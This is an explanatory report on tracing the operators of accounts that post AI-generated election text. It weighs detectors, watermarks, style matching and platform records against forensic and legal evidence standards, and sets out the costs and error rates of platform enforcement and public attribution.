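| Zurich experiment | The researchers' disclosure | The researchers' disclosure |

Text analysis alone didn't identify the operator in any of these cases. It contributed most in the fox8 case, where it led only to a set of accounts. The refusal messages would be a weaker clue today, because operators can filter them out with one line of code and anyone can type a fake one to make a rival look like a bot.

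Four cases can't show how often tracing succeeds, and neither could a longer list of published cases. Companies and researchers report only the operations they find, so an operator who made no mistakes, or whose provider noticed nothing, would not appear in any report. Model providers also report only on their own customers, so their reports miss operators who ran an open model on their own computers. The published cases probably make operators look more careless than they are.

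### What to request for the election account, and when

The investigator of the 20 posts should start with the records that disappear first. If the style comparison or a watermark test suggests a provider, the investigator should immediately ask it to preserve any matching conversations, before the 30 days run out. Preservation doesn't require the provider to reveal anything, so it may be easier to obtain than the records themselves. The request should include the exact wording and publication time of every post, so the provider can search for the text and compare the times.

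The request to the platform should cover the account's full login history, because operators tend to make mistakes when an account is new. It should also ask whether the same phone number, device or connection appears on other accounts. A private investigator or journalist will usually get neither set of records and can only hand the evidence to the companies. Police and regulators may be able to compel the companies to release the records.

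If both sets of records lead to the same person, they are much stronger evidence that this person is the operator than any comparison of writing style. If they lead to a marketing agency, the agency ran the account, but its client may have ordered the posts, and investigators would need the contract or invoices to establish that. If the operator ran an open model and always used a VPN, there is no model provider to ask, and the platform will have little identifying information. The best remaining leads are then outside the account, in what the operator paid for, linked to or told a colleague.

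## Stating how strong the evidence is: the standards of forensic linguistics

The investigator may now have a detector's flags, a likely model family, a watermark result and a suspect whose writing resembles the posts. Forensic linguists, who study language as legal evidence, have argued for decades about how to turn such findings into a statement that a judge, an editor or a platform can rely on. By their standards, no test that uses only the text can identify the source of a single short post, but a well-calibrated test of all 20 posts can support a modest conclusion about whether a machine wrote them.

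### What courts and standards bodies require

In US federal courts, the judge decides whether a jury may hear an expert. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed five factors for the judge to consider: whether the expert's theory is testable, whether it has been peer-reviewed, its known or potential error rate, whether standards control its use, and whether the relevant experts generally accept it. A method doesn't have to satisfy all five.

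Federal Rule of Evidence 702 turns the same concerns into requirements. Expert testimony must help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, and come from reliable methods that the expert has reliably applied to the case. Since December 2023, the rule has stated that the side offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets these requirements. Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) explains that many courts had been treating them as matters for the jury to weigh. A judge can accept that authorship analysis works in general and still exclude an expert who applied a method tested on novels to a 45-word post.

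In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists advising the White House, set a stricter test. It accepted a forensic method as valid only if studies had shown it to be "repeatable, reproducible, and accurate, at levels that have been measured" and that suited the intended use. Experience and professional judgement could not replace such studies. Past cases could not either, because the true answer is usually unknown. PCAST also wanted experts to report how high the error rate could plausibly be, given the number of tests. For fingerprints, that upper limit was one false match in 306 in one study and one in 18 in another. PCAST did not examine authorship analysis.

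Under the 2015 guideline on evaluative reporting from the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI), an expert states at least two competing propositions, such as "the suspect wrote the posts" and "another supporter of the same candidate wrote them", and reports the likelihood ratio of the findings. In the guideline's example scale for putting likelihood ratios into words, a ratio between 2 and 10 is "weak" support, one between 10 and 100 is "moderate", and one between 10,000 and a million is "very strong".

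The expert does not say how likely it is that the suspect wrote the posts. *Validation in Forensic Text Comparison* (Ishihara, Kulkarni, Carne and colleagues, 2024) explains that this probability depends on the other evidence in the case, which the expert has not weighed, and that deciding it is the court's job. The paper also reports that the UK's Forensic Science Regulator set October 2026 as the deadline for the main forensic disciplines there to use likelihood ratios.

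ISO 21043, an international standard for forensic science, covers the process from collecting items to reporting on them. Its parts on interpretation and reporting, published in 2025, follow a similar logic to ENFSI's. They distinguish evaluative work, which weighs findings under competing propositions, from investigative work, which only suggests where to look next. Ranking model families by style is mostly investigative, because it mainly helps investigators decide which provider to ask first.

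### The stalled US rule on AI output

Rule 702 covers expert witnesses, so it doesn't clearly apply when a platform employee pastes 20 posts into a detector and gives the court a printout that reads "98% AI-generated". The federal committee on evidence rules, which Furman chairs, drafted a new Rule 707 to close this gap. The first version, which UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* reproduces, would have applied Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert. Many commenters thought the term covered too much. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group, called the rule overly broad.

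On 7 May 2026 the committee revised the rule instead of advancing it. The new draft covers only AI output and would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. According to the draft's explanatory note, judges would consider whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether independent evaluators have had access to the system, and whether anyone has validated it in circumstances "sufficiently similar to the case at hand". Few detectors could meet that last condition for 45-word posts.

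A companion draft, Rule 901(c), covers claims that evidence, including text, was fabricated with generative AI. A defendant who claimed that a rival had used a chatbot to fake incriminating posts would first have to offer enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. The other side would then have to show that the posts were more likely than not authentic.

Neither draft is close to taking effect. The committee that supervises Furman's committee took no action on Rule 707 in June. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from LCJ, a group that represents companies and defence lawyers, describes a symposium planned for October on whether either rule is necessary. PRIA's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* gives 15 October as the date of the advisory committee's meeting. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys,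 Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even before that, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put Rule 707 more than three years from taking effect.

### Distinctive features or measured ratios

Forensic linguists traditionally look for unusual features that two texts share. *Forensic Linguistics* (2024), a law review article, calls this the qualitative approach. It assumes that each person has an idiolect, their own version of the language. Malcolm Coulthard, one of the field's founders, argues that an idiolect appears in "distinctive and cumulatively unique" choices of words and constructions.

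*Who Wrote This?: Modern Forensic Authorship Analysis as a Model for Valid Forensic Science* (Ainsworth and Juola, 2019) describes a kidnapping case in Illinois. The ransom note told the recipient to leave the money on the "devil strip" at a street corner. The linguist Roger Shuy knew that people around Akron, Ohio, use this term for the grass between the pavement and the road. Only one suspect came from Akron, and the police investigation led to a conviction.

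Coulthard applied the same approach to very short texts in the case of Jenny Nicholl, an English teenager who disappeared in 2005. He compared messages sent from her phone after she vanished with her earlier messages and with David Hodgson's. The later messages had "me" and "meself" where she had usually written "my" and "myself", and Hodgson's had the same forms. A jury that also heard other evidence convicted Hodgson of murder in 2008. The comparison was unusually easy because there were only two realistic authors.

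The same method can point to the wrong person. In 2018 the New York Times published an anonymous op-ed by a senior official in the Trump administration. Amateur investigators suspected Vice President Mike Pence because it contained the word "lodestar", which he had used in several speeches. Miles Taylor, an official at the Department of Homeland Security, revealed in 2020 that he had written it. Nobody had measured how many other officials used the word, and anyone who searches a text for a link to a famous person will probably find one.

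The law professor Lawrence Solan illustrated the problem with two imaginary experts, Lucy and Lacy. Lucy uses an algorithm that gets 88% of test cases right. Lacy uses 36 style markers and is confident in her conclusions, but she has never tested her method on texts whose author she knew. Lacy may be more accurate, but a jury cannot know. If Lucy's algorithm produces false matches and false exclusions at the same 12% rate, her verdict has a likelihood ratio of about 7, which is only "weak" support on ENFSI's example scale. No ratio can be calculated for Lacy's verdict because her error rates are unknown.

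Ainsworth and Juola argue that testing has made authorship analysis a model for other forensic sciences. Since 2004, researchers have held competitions using texts whose true authors are known only to the organisers. In a 2013 competition with 30 English problems, eight of 18 teams were at least 70% accurate, two did worse than guessing, and a combination of all 18 entries got 26 problems right (86.7%). These tests are useful but small, and the combination's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 69% to 96%. The texts were also fragments of computer science textbooks, which have little in common with election posts.

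Juola's best-known case shows how a measured method works. In 2013 a newspaper asked him whether J.K. Rowling had written a detective novel published under the name Robert Galbraith. He compared the book with one novel by Rowling and one each by three other British women who wrote crime fiction. He ran four tests, on word lengths, four-character sequences, word pairs and the 100 most common words, and kept only authors who were among the two closest matches on every test. Only Rowling remained, and she later confirmed that she had written the book.

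If the tests were independent, an author picked at random from the four would have a 1 in 16 chance of surviving them all. Ainsworth and Juola treat them as independent, but the tests overlap, because common words also appear in the word pairs and the four-character sequences. If the tests always agreed, the chance would be 1 in 2. The result therefore had a likelihood ratio between 2 and 16, and much of the confidence in the attribution came from the rumour that had prompted the analysis.

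The two approaches are compatible, because an investigator can count distinctive features. For the election account, one person could list the unusual features of the 20 posts before seeing any suspect's writing, and another could count how many of several hundred comparison accounts share them. This would also reduce contextual bias, the tendency to find a match with someone already under suspicion. Grant (2022) argues in *The Idea of Progress in Forensic Authorship Analysis* that linguists should validate the protocol for answering a case question, not just a system or general approach. By that standard, the investigator would need to test the whole procedure, including the human choices, on mock accounts whose operators are known.

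According to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), earlier calls for validation have "acquired new urgency", partly because people can now have a model do some of their writing. For example, a model told to sound like somebody from Akron may well use the local term "devil strip".

### Why the test data must match the case

Ishihara and colleagues measured what happens when an expert calibrates a method on the wrong texts. They counted how often 140 common words and punctuation marks appeared in Amazon reviews of about 700 to 800 words. A statistical model turned the counts for two reviews into a score, and the researchers used further reviews to work out how to convert scores into likelihood ratios. They made the test pairs deliberately hard by pairing a review of a beauty product with one of a film or TV programme.

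They scored the ratios with a cost called Cllr:

Cllr = ½ · [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-author pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-author pairs]

A perfect system has a cost of 0. A system that always gives a ratio of 1, and so provides no information, has a cost of 1. Strong errors have a higher cost than weak ones. For two texts by different authors, a ratio of 10 in favour of the same author has a cost of 3.5, and a ratio of 100 has a cost of 6.7. The total combines the cost of failing to separate the two kinds of pair and the cost of giving ratios of the wrong size. The table shows averages over six runs.

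| Reviews used for comparison and calibration | Poor separation | Wrong-sized ratios | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty and film, as in the test | 0.74 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| Food and phones | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.93 |
| Random topics | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.98 |
| Kitchenware and electronics | 0.74 | 0.55 | 1.29 |

The system separated authors equally well in all four cases, but with the wrong calibration data its likelihood ratios were too extreme in both directions. A ranking would not have revealed this problem. When the system was calibrated on reviews of kitchenware and electronics, which resemble each other, a court would have been better off without the evidence. Calibrating on a random mix of topics was barely better than having no evidence, though it might seem the safe choice. Even with matched calibration data, the system provided little information, although the reviews were about 16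 times as long as an election post.

The detector results on short Kazakh texts and on political comments support testing a method on texts of the same length and genre as those in the case. For the election account, the comparison posts should therefore match the account's posts in length, subject and platform. If the investigator compares the posts with a suspect's work emails, the test pairs should also consist of posts and emails.

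The size of the comparison set also limits the ratio an investigator can defend. Ishihara and colleagues cite research in which samples from 40 to 60 authors were enough to separate authors almost as well as possible. But a test that makes no false matches among 60 authors can support a ratio of only about 20, and a test that makes none among 300 can support a ratio of about 100. A statistical model can produce larger ratios from the same data, but they depend on its assumptions about rare cases that nobody has observed.

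### How the four kinds of test measure up

The table applies the standards to posts of about 60 tokens. "Style matching" means linking posts to an operator by writing style.

| Requirement | Detectors | Model classifiers | Watermark tests | Style matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testable (Daubert) | Pass | Pass | Pass, but outsiders need the provider's permission | Pass |
| Peer review (Daubert) | Pass for published methods | Partial | Pass for SynthID-Text, lacks data for textGrain | Pass |
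| Known error rate (Daubert) | Fail: false positives range from about 1% to over 70% | Lacks data on whole posts | Partial: false positives can be calculated, detection rates are extrapolated | Partial for typed posts, lacks data for chatbot posts |
| Controlling standards (Daubert) | Fail | Fail | Fail | Partial: protocols exist, but none is compulsory |
| General acceptance (Daubert) | Fail | Fail | Partial: in research only | Partial: experts disagree on methods |
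| Realistic tests (PCAST, Rule 702) | Partial | Lacks data | Lacks data | Partial for typed posts |
| Ratio against a stated alternative (ENFSI, ISO) | Pass after calibration, fail for a vendor's percentage | Fail if the true model may be missing | Pass against unmarked text, lacks data for edited human text | Pass for calibrated systems, fail for opinion alone |

Tamim and Khan judge watermarks more harshly in their study of 50-token texts. They pass all three schemes on testability and peer review, give partial credit for general acceptance, and fail them on error rates and controlling standards. The schemes fail on error rates, they argue, because the measured rates are high and change with the settings and the editing. This reasoning confuses missed watermarks with false positives. The green-list detector missed 70% of marked texts but flagged none of 237 human ones, so its false-positive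 rate was probably below 1.6%. A positive result would then have a likelihood ratio of at least 19, despite the misses.

An operator cannot remove the watermark from a published post by rewording a copy. The prosecution would therefore still have its evidence even if, as they also imagine, a defence lawyer paraphrased the text and showed that the detector no longer responded.

Any table of passes and fails can mislead, as Tamim and Khan found with their own scoring system, which awards up to 60 points on 12 criteria. Of the three schemes they scored, the one that missed the most marked texts got the highest score, 40, which was just enough to count as "conditionally" ready. For the election account, the gaps in the table matter more than a total, because peer review cannot make up for the lack of data on how often a classifier names the wrong model for a 45-word post.

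### Combining the evidence about the election account

A likelihood ratio applies only to the claims it compares. A detector's flag may have a ratio of 80 for "a machine wrote this" against "a person wrote this". If all the suspects have access to a chatbot, the same flag has a ratio of about 1 for "this suspect ran the account" against "another suspect did".

Suppose a style comparison matches the true operator 80% of the time and anyone else 1% of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of 80. Suppose also that 10,000 people are equally likely to be the operator, and that one of them, the suspect, matches. The match raises the odds that the suspect is the operator from 1 to 9,999 to 80 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.8%. About 100 of the other people would match too. Raising the probability to 95% would take a likelihood ratio of about 190,000.

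If a provider's records or a detail in the posts had already narrowed the field to 20 campaign workers, the same match would raise the probability that the suspect was responsible from 5% to 81%. The evidence used to narrow the field has to be separate from the match. An investigator who finds a suspect by searching for nurses with three children can't then count the job and the children as further evidence.

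Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if the tests are independent under each proposition. If three detectors each flag 80% of machine-written accounts and 1% of human ones, multiplying their ratios gives 512,000. But human writing that triggers one detector often triggers others, as it did in the 2023 experiment with non-native essays. Suppose 60% of the human accounts flagged by the first detector also trigger the second, and 80% of those trigger the third. Then 0.48% of human accounts trigger all three. If the corresponding figures for machine-written accounts are 95% and 97%, about 74% of those accounts trigger all three. The combined ratio is 74 divided by 0.48, or about 154, which is less than double the first detector's ratio of 80.

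Evidence combines better when it comes from different sources. If a person wrote the posts without help, the results of a watermark test and a detector are independent, because the watermark key has nothing to do with the person's style. But both tests could flag 20 posts that a voter wrote and had Claude translate, so positive results from both would not prove that Claude composed them.

Stronger evidence that a chatbot wrote the election posts can make a style match with a suspect less useful, because the match may only mean that the suspect uses the same chatbot. Suppose 5% of the other 9,999 people also publish that chatbot's text, and that they match as often as the true operator would. The false-positive rate then rises from 1% to about 5%, and the ratio falls from 80 to about 16.

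### Writing the conclusion

Suppose the investigator sets a threshold for the average detector score of 20 posts before scoring the election account. They test it on 300 comparison accounts run by people and on 100 accounts for which a chatbot wrote the posts, given only a topic and a stance. No human account reaches the threshold, and 90 of the chatbot accounts do. Allowing for chance, the false-positive rate could be as high as 1% and the true-positive rate as low as 84%. If the election account reaches the threshold, a cautious likelihood ratio is about 80, or "moderate" support on ENFSI's example scale.

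A sound conclusion would be: "This result is about 80 times more probable if a chatbot given a topic and a stance wrote the 20 posts than if a person like those behind our 300 comparison accounts wrote them." The analyst should then state what the test left out, such as posts that a person drafted and a chatbot reworded, and add that the result doesn't identify the model or the operator.

The conclusion "Our analysis shows with 98.8% certainty that the suspect used ChatGPT to write these posts" would be unsound. The figure is 80 divided by 81, which is the probability of machine writing only if human and machine writing were equally likely before the test. The test also did not compare ChatGPT with other models or the suspect with other people, so it can't support naming either one.

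The investigator should also keep the exact posts, the raw scores, the detector's version number and the comparison accounts. Companies update their detectors, so without these records another expert may be unable to reproduce the score a year later. Under the draft note to Rule 707, judges would consider whether the output can be reproduced or audited.

### Standards outside the courtroom

Daubert is arguably too strict for most people who trace posts, since they will never present their findings in court. Tamim and Khan agree that their courtroom standard is the wrong one for platform filtering, tracking where content came from, or internal audits. A test with a likelihood ratio of only 4 can help a moderator choose which posts to read first. At a base rate of 5%, about 17% of the posts it flags would be machine-written, so the moderator would find them more than three times as fast as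 by reading at random. A researcher estimating the share of machine-written posts on a platform doesn't need to be right about any single post, as long as the error rates are known.

Platform moderation can do without the controlling standards and the formal admissibility hearing, but the arithmetic is the same as in court. Moderators still need error rates for posts of the right length and kind, and three detectors that make the same mistakes still don't count as independent evidence. With no jury to supply the base rate, the platform has to estimate it as well as the likelihood ratio. It helps to record the two separately, so that a reviewer who disagrees about the base rate can still use the likelihood ratio.

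The standard should be stricter when a mistake would do more harm, and a claim made outside court can do as much harm as a verdict. When the anonymous op-ed appeared in 2018, a news organisation asked Juola whether he would analyse it. Ainsworth and Juola point out that any official he named would probably have lost their job, and that colleagues suspected of sympathising might have been dismissed too. They concluded that only a scientifically validated analysis would be acceptable, even though no court was involved.

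## When tracing can justify platform enforcement or public attribution

The same finding can be strong enough for one response and far too weak for another, because some mistakes do more harm. Sending the 20 election posts to a moderator by mistake wastes a few minutes of the moderator's time, but naming the wrong person as their operator could lead to that person losing their job. On its own, the wording of a short post justifies little more than a closer look. Enforcement usually needs evidence of what the account did, and public attribution needs records or documents that lead to the operator.

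### What platforms forbid now

Most of the rules that could apply to the election account concern conduct. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy covers deception by a network of inauthentic accounts, pages or groups that the same people control. Meta applies it "agnostic of content or ideology" and removes the networks it finds. The approach is older than ChatGPT. *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (Gleicher, 2019), by Meta's then head of cybersecurity policy, reported more than 50 such takedowns in a year. A network of fake accounts breaks this rule whether people write its posts by hand or use a chatbot.

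X requires accounts to be genuine. It prohibits automated accounts that don't comply with its developer policy and the deceptive use of manufactured identities. X's *Developer Agreement* comes closer to regulating AI text, since developers need approval before their software posts AI-generated replies and must label those replies. Even approved software may not impersonate humans. Someone who pastes a chatbot's words into the app by hand appears to fall outside these terms.

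Rules about undisclosed AI content mostly concern pictures, sound and video. Free Press Journal's *Crackdown On Fake War Footage?* (2026) reports that in March 2026 X announced a 90-day suspension from its revenue-sharing programme for creators who post AI-generated videos of armed conflict without disclosure, and a permanent suspension for a second offence. The Express Tribune's *X suspends revenue sharing for undisclosed AI war videos* reports that X would find violations through Community Notes, its crowd-sourced fact-checking system, and metadata and other technical signals. Plain text has no metadata to check. X's head of product also described a man running 31 accounts that posted such videos. All the accounts had been hacked and renamed "Iran War Monitor" or something similar, so X could have closed them for the hacking alone, regardless of how the videos were made.

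Some sites act on a post's wording. Pangram advertises that Quora, a question-and-answer site, uses Pangram's detector to moderate millions of posts and flag AI-generated ones. This is the vendor's own claim, and many Quora answers are much longer than an election post.

The EU's disclosure duty for AI text doesn't require platforms to trace posts either. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, notes that under the Commission's draft guidelines, services that only host or spread other people's content generally don't count as "deployers", who have the duty to label. The AI Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. So a voter who has a chatbot write 20 posts generally has no duty to say so, while an agency that publishes the same 20 posts for a client may have one, and analyzing the text can't distinguish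 the two cases.

### Ranking the responses by the harm of a mistake

A response makes sense when its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm. If p is the probability that the claim is true, B the good that a correct action does and H the harm that a wrong one does, the condition is

p / (1 − p) > H / B.

If a pointless review does a tenth as much harm as a useful one does good, a 9% probability is enough to justify a review. If banning an innocent person does 50 times as much harm as banning a real offender does good, the platform needs 98%. Nobody can measure the harm (H) and benefit (B) precisely, but to use the formula a platform has to state how many wrongful bans it would accept for each correct one.

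Tracing must also establish a fact that justifies the response. Few platforms ban posts written with a chatbot, so even near-certainty that a machine wrote the posts usually isn't a reason to remove them. The table ranks the main responses by how much harm a mistake would cause, from least to most.

| Response | What a mistake does | Evidence that would suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Send to human review | Wastes a few minutes | One detector flag |
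| Label as AI text | Tells readers that a person's own words are a machine's | The author's disclosure, or a provider's watermark in the pooled posts, with a label that claims only AI processing |
| Limit reach | Quietly silences a voter before an election | Signs of automation or coordination, such as many accounts posting the same text within minutes |
| Ask the holder for verification | Delays an honest user and may endanger someone who needs anonymity | A pooled detector or watermark result, plus a sign of a false identity |
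| Remove the posts | Deletes lawful speech | A specific rule that the posts or the account broke |
| Ban the account | Shuts a person out of a public debate | Platform records showing a false identity or a deceptive network |
| Name the model | Links a company to words it may never have produced | A watermark test on the pooled posts, or an exact copy in the provider's records that predates publication |
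| Name a person or organisation | Can cost a job, a business or someone's safety | Records that lead to the same party, plus an independent source such as an invoice |
| Name a state | Can bring sanctions or retaliation against the wrong country | Proof of the organisation responsible, plus proof that a government directed or paid it |

Parts of this order are debatable. Naming the wrong model mainly harms a company that can defend itself, so some people would rank it below a ban. A verification request is a nuisance for most users, but for a dissident it may be worse than losing a post. A platform can reduce that harm by accepting something less revealing, such as a phone number, instead of an identity document.

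Limiting the reach of someone's posts deserves more caution than platforms may be inclined to give it, because the person often doesn't notice. They could complain about a missing post, but if their posts reach a tenth of their usual audience, they may assume that people lost interest.

### A 1% error rate on 10 million posts

Suppose people write 10 million posts a day on a platform and chatbots write another 500,000. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag 100,000 human posts. If it caught 80% of the machine-written posts, it would correctly flag 400,000, so four in five flags would be correct. Those rates are optimistic. At the rates Janga and Zhan measured for Binoculars on 50-token texts, the platform would get 108,000 correct flags and 490,000 wrong ones.

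Running a detector is cheap. Jabarian and Imas report that Pangram costs an average of $0.0016 to check a passage of under 50 words, so checking all 10.5 million posts would cost about $17,000 a day. Their figure of $0.0017 per correctly flagged AI passage assumes that every passage submitted is AI-written. Fewer than one in 20 posts on this platform are AI-written, so each correct flag would cost about 4 cents, 25 times as much.

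Human judgement costs far more. The next table assumes that a reviewer costs $15 an hour and works eight hours a day. A quick reading takes two minutes, and handling a complaint or fully checking the account's records takes ten. Reviewers are assumed to be right 61% of the time on a quick reading, as people were when they judged ordinary GPT-4o tweets in the experiment by Dawkins and colleagues. In a full check, they confirm 80% of correct flags and clear 95% of wrong ones, but both rates are guesses.

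| What the platform does | Human posts wrongly penalised per day | Machine posts penalised per day | Reviewers | Daily cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on every flag | 100,000 | 400,000 | 0 | $0 |
| Acts on every flag, then hears complaints | 92,000 | 400,000 | 375 | $45,000 |
| Reads each flagged post first | 39,000 | 244,000 | 2,100 | $250,000 |
| Checks each account's records first | 5,000 | 320,000 | 10,400 | $1,250,000 |

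Complaints barely help because most people don't make them. In the second row's scenario, 10% of wrongly flagged authors complain and 80% of them succeed, while 2% of correctly flagged authors complain and fail. If every wrongly flagged author complained, the platform would correct 80,000 mistakes but need more than 2,000 reviewers. It is also unclear what evidence an author could offer. A student accused of using AI to write an essay may have drafts and notes, but few people have drafts of a 45-word post.

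Reading the posts removes about 60% of the mistaken flags but throws away almost 40% of the correct ones. The real result is probably worse, since the wording that misled the detector may mislead the reviewer too. Checking the account's records works better because it brings in new information, but it is a huge job. Meta's *Inauthentic behaviour* policy for advertisers mentions a global team of over 15,000 reviewers for everything on Facebook, and the full check would occupy more than two thirds as many people on a single question. A platform could reduce the work by checking accounts with several flagged posts first.

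Even a test that pools all of an account's posts can wrongly flag many people when a platform applies it at scale. If 500,000 people post about an election and the test wrongly flags 1% of them, it flags 5,000 innocent accounts. To expect no more than five, the platform needs a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. Showing that the rate is that low takes about 300,000 human comparison accounts with no wrong flags. The 300 accounts that would support a cautious expert report are far too few to justify automatic bans.

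### The duty to give reasons and hear complaints

In the EU, the Digital Services Act (DSA) makes it harder to penalise posts in bulk on weak evidence. Article 17 requires a platform to give the user a specific statement of reasons when it removes a post, reduces its visibility, cuts off payments or suspends an account because the content is illegal or breaks the platform's terms. X would have to give one when it suspends an EU user from revenue sharing, and probably also when it locks an account until its holder passes a verification check. Article 17 doesn't mention labels, although the Commission's public database of these statements has a category for labelled content. The exemption for deceptive, high-volume commercial spam wouldn't cover 20 posts about an election, because they aren't commercial.

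The platform's statement to the user has to give the facts behind the decision, the law or term that the user broke, and whether the platform used automated means. A platform whose terms don't restrict AI text therefore has no contractual ground to cite against a post for being written by a chatbot. Even if the terms do restrict AI text, "our software scored your post 98% AI-generated" gives the user almost nothing to answer. But an innocent user could contest "this account shares a phone number with 11 others whose profiles claim to be different people", perhaps by explaining that a charity runs all 12.

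Under Article 20, users can complain free of charge for at least six months after the decision. Qualified staff must supervise complaint handling, and the platform may not decide complaints by automated means alone. A user who loses can go to a certified dispute settlement body under Article 21. Its decisions don't bind the platform, but the platform pays the body's fees in most cases, even when the platform wins. Small companies are largely exempt from the complaint rules.

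These duties give platforms a financial reason to keep wrong flags rare. They also make investigations harder, since a guilty operator who receives a precise statement of reasons learns which mistake to avoid next time. Article 17 requires reasons to be only as precise and specific as is reasonably possible in the circumstances, which gives platforms some room to limit the detail they disclose.

### The dispute over weak signals

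Jabarian and Imas would let each institution use detectors widely, despite the errors, under its own cap on false positives. They also want routine public audits of detectors, like stress tests for banks, so that platforms can reset their thresholds before abuse becomes widespread. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints*, written about an earlier generation of models, argues that watermarks can realistically make evasion harder, so that most text from popular models is identifiable, but will be of limited use where the stakes are high.

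Weak signals are most clearly useful when applied to many posts at once. If a detector with the rates above flags 2% of posts one month and 4.4% the next, the machine-written share has risen from about 1.3% to 4.3%. These estimates subtract the 1% false-positive rate from the share flagged, then divide by 0.79, the detection rate minus the false-positive rate. A platform can respond by moving moderators or tightening limits on new accounts without accusing anyone. But when the machine-written share is small, the estimate is sensitive to errors in the false-positive rate. If the real rate were 1.5%, the first month's estimate would be 0.6%.

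Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026), by Mike Masnick, takes nearly the opposite position. Masnick doesn't mind people losing the chance to cheat, but he worries that hostile readers will use watermark detectors to attack people who use AI reasonably, for example to review a draft, because a watermark reduces many kinds of use to whether someone used AI at all. He thinks the EU wrote the rule for a wave of deepfakes that never really came. His point about binary results is strong because, as Stan's complaint about marks on proofread text suggests, a mark doesn't reliably indicate that anyone did something wrong.

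A weak signal can still justify sending a post to a reviewer. This doesn't count against the post's author, provided that the reviewer can clear the account and the platform keeps no record of the suspicion. The risk is that reviewers gradually start treating a flag meant for triage as a verdict, because a reviewer who has two minutes and sees a score of 98% will be tempted to agree with it.

Platforms that enforce rules on conduct can mostly ignore who wrote the posts, as when one person runs 12 accounts posing as 12 voters. Conduct seems the best basis for enforcement, but it has gaps. Twenty volunteers who post a campaign's chatbot text under their own names aren't lying about their identity, and Meta's rule on networks of fake accounts doesn't clearly cover them. A careful operator with a single fake account also leaves little evidence of misconduct. Wording can sometimes lead investigators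 to the conduct, as the refusal messages did in the fox8 case, so detectors still have some use in choosing which accounts to investigate.

### Why providers restrict their detectors

AI providers' caution about detection supports giving text evidence a limited role. Rijo reports that OpenAI is keeping its detector off the public web because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". OpenAI describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations, and says views on their responsible use are still developing. Anthropic warns that a detected mark is "not fully conclusive".

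In January 2023, OpenAI released a public classifier that, in its own tests, caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text, a likelihood ratio of about 3. It withdrew the tool that July "due to its low rate of accuracy", according to Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text*.

Accuracy on long text was apparently not the obstacle to releasing the watermark OpenAI later developed. The Decoder reports that the watermark was claimed to be 99.9% effective given enough text, and that people in a global survey for OpenAI supported detection by four to one. A spokesperson said OpenAI was hesitating partly because the watermark might affect non-native English speakers. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that OpenAI had also surveyed ChatGPT's users, and nearly 30% said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't.

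So providers also have commercial reasons for restraint. *Position* (2025), a paper on incentives, argues that watermarking brings a provider only modest benefits when its sole purpose is to prevent misuse. The providers' stated reasons could still be true, since a public detector would let anyone check other people's posts and let an operator reword a post until it tested negative.

Public attribution is weaker when access to the watermark detector is restricted because, as ArentFox Schiff points out, nobody outside the provider can independently confirm a test result. A second approved organisation could submit the same posts, but it would be using the same detector. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* that newsrooms may be able to apply for OpenAI's tool. If a newspaper published a positive result, its readers would still have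 to trust OpenAI.

### Naming an operator in public

Wording plays a minor part in published frameworks for attributing influence operations. James Pamment and Victoria Smith's *Attributing Information Influence Operations* (2022) sorts evidence into technical (such as website registrations and network addresses), behavioural (such as posting patterns) and contextual (such as whose interests the messages serve). It also distinguishes evidence that anyone can see from evidence that only companies or governments hold. A finding that a chatbot wrote the election posts would be weak behavioural evidence, because so many unrelated people use the same chatbots.

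US intelligence agencies follow a 2015 directive that separates probability from confidence. "Likely" means 55% to 80%, "very likely" 80% to 95% and "almost certain" 95% to 99%. High, moderate or low confidence describes how good the sources and reasoning are, so an agency can judge something very likely but have low confidence in that judgment. Agencies can also disagree, as in January 2017, when the CIA and FBI had high confidence that Russia's president had tried to help Donald Trump win the 2016 election, while the National Security Agency had moderate confidence.

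The distinction helps with the election account. If a pooled test has a likelihood ratio of 80 and the base rate is 5%, the probability that a chatbot wrote the posts is 81%, or "very likely". If the base rate is 2%, the probability is 62%, or only "likely". Since the base rate is a guess, a careful analyst would report the range with low or moderate confidence.

Naming a state requires further evidence, because an operator can share a government's views without taking its orders. In a 2025 report, the EU's diplomatic service set out degrees of connection to a state, from official channels, through outlets the state controls or is covertly linked to, to channels that merely align with it. Text can show alignment but not who paid for the posts.

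Even organisations with good evidence sometimes name the wrong party. In 2018 a British government analysis described a Twitter account called Ian56 as a Russian bot, and its owner, a British man, appeared on television to show that he was neither Russian nor a bot. Twitter had far better records than any outside analyst, but in early 2019 it removed 228 accounts from its published list of Russian troll accounts after concluding that a network in Venezuela had run them. A correction can't easily undo the harm to someone whom strangers have already accused of working for a foreign government. Public mistakes also give real operators an excuse to dismiss later accusations.

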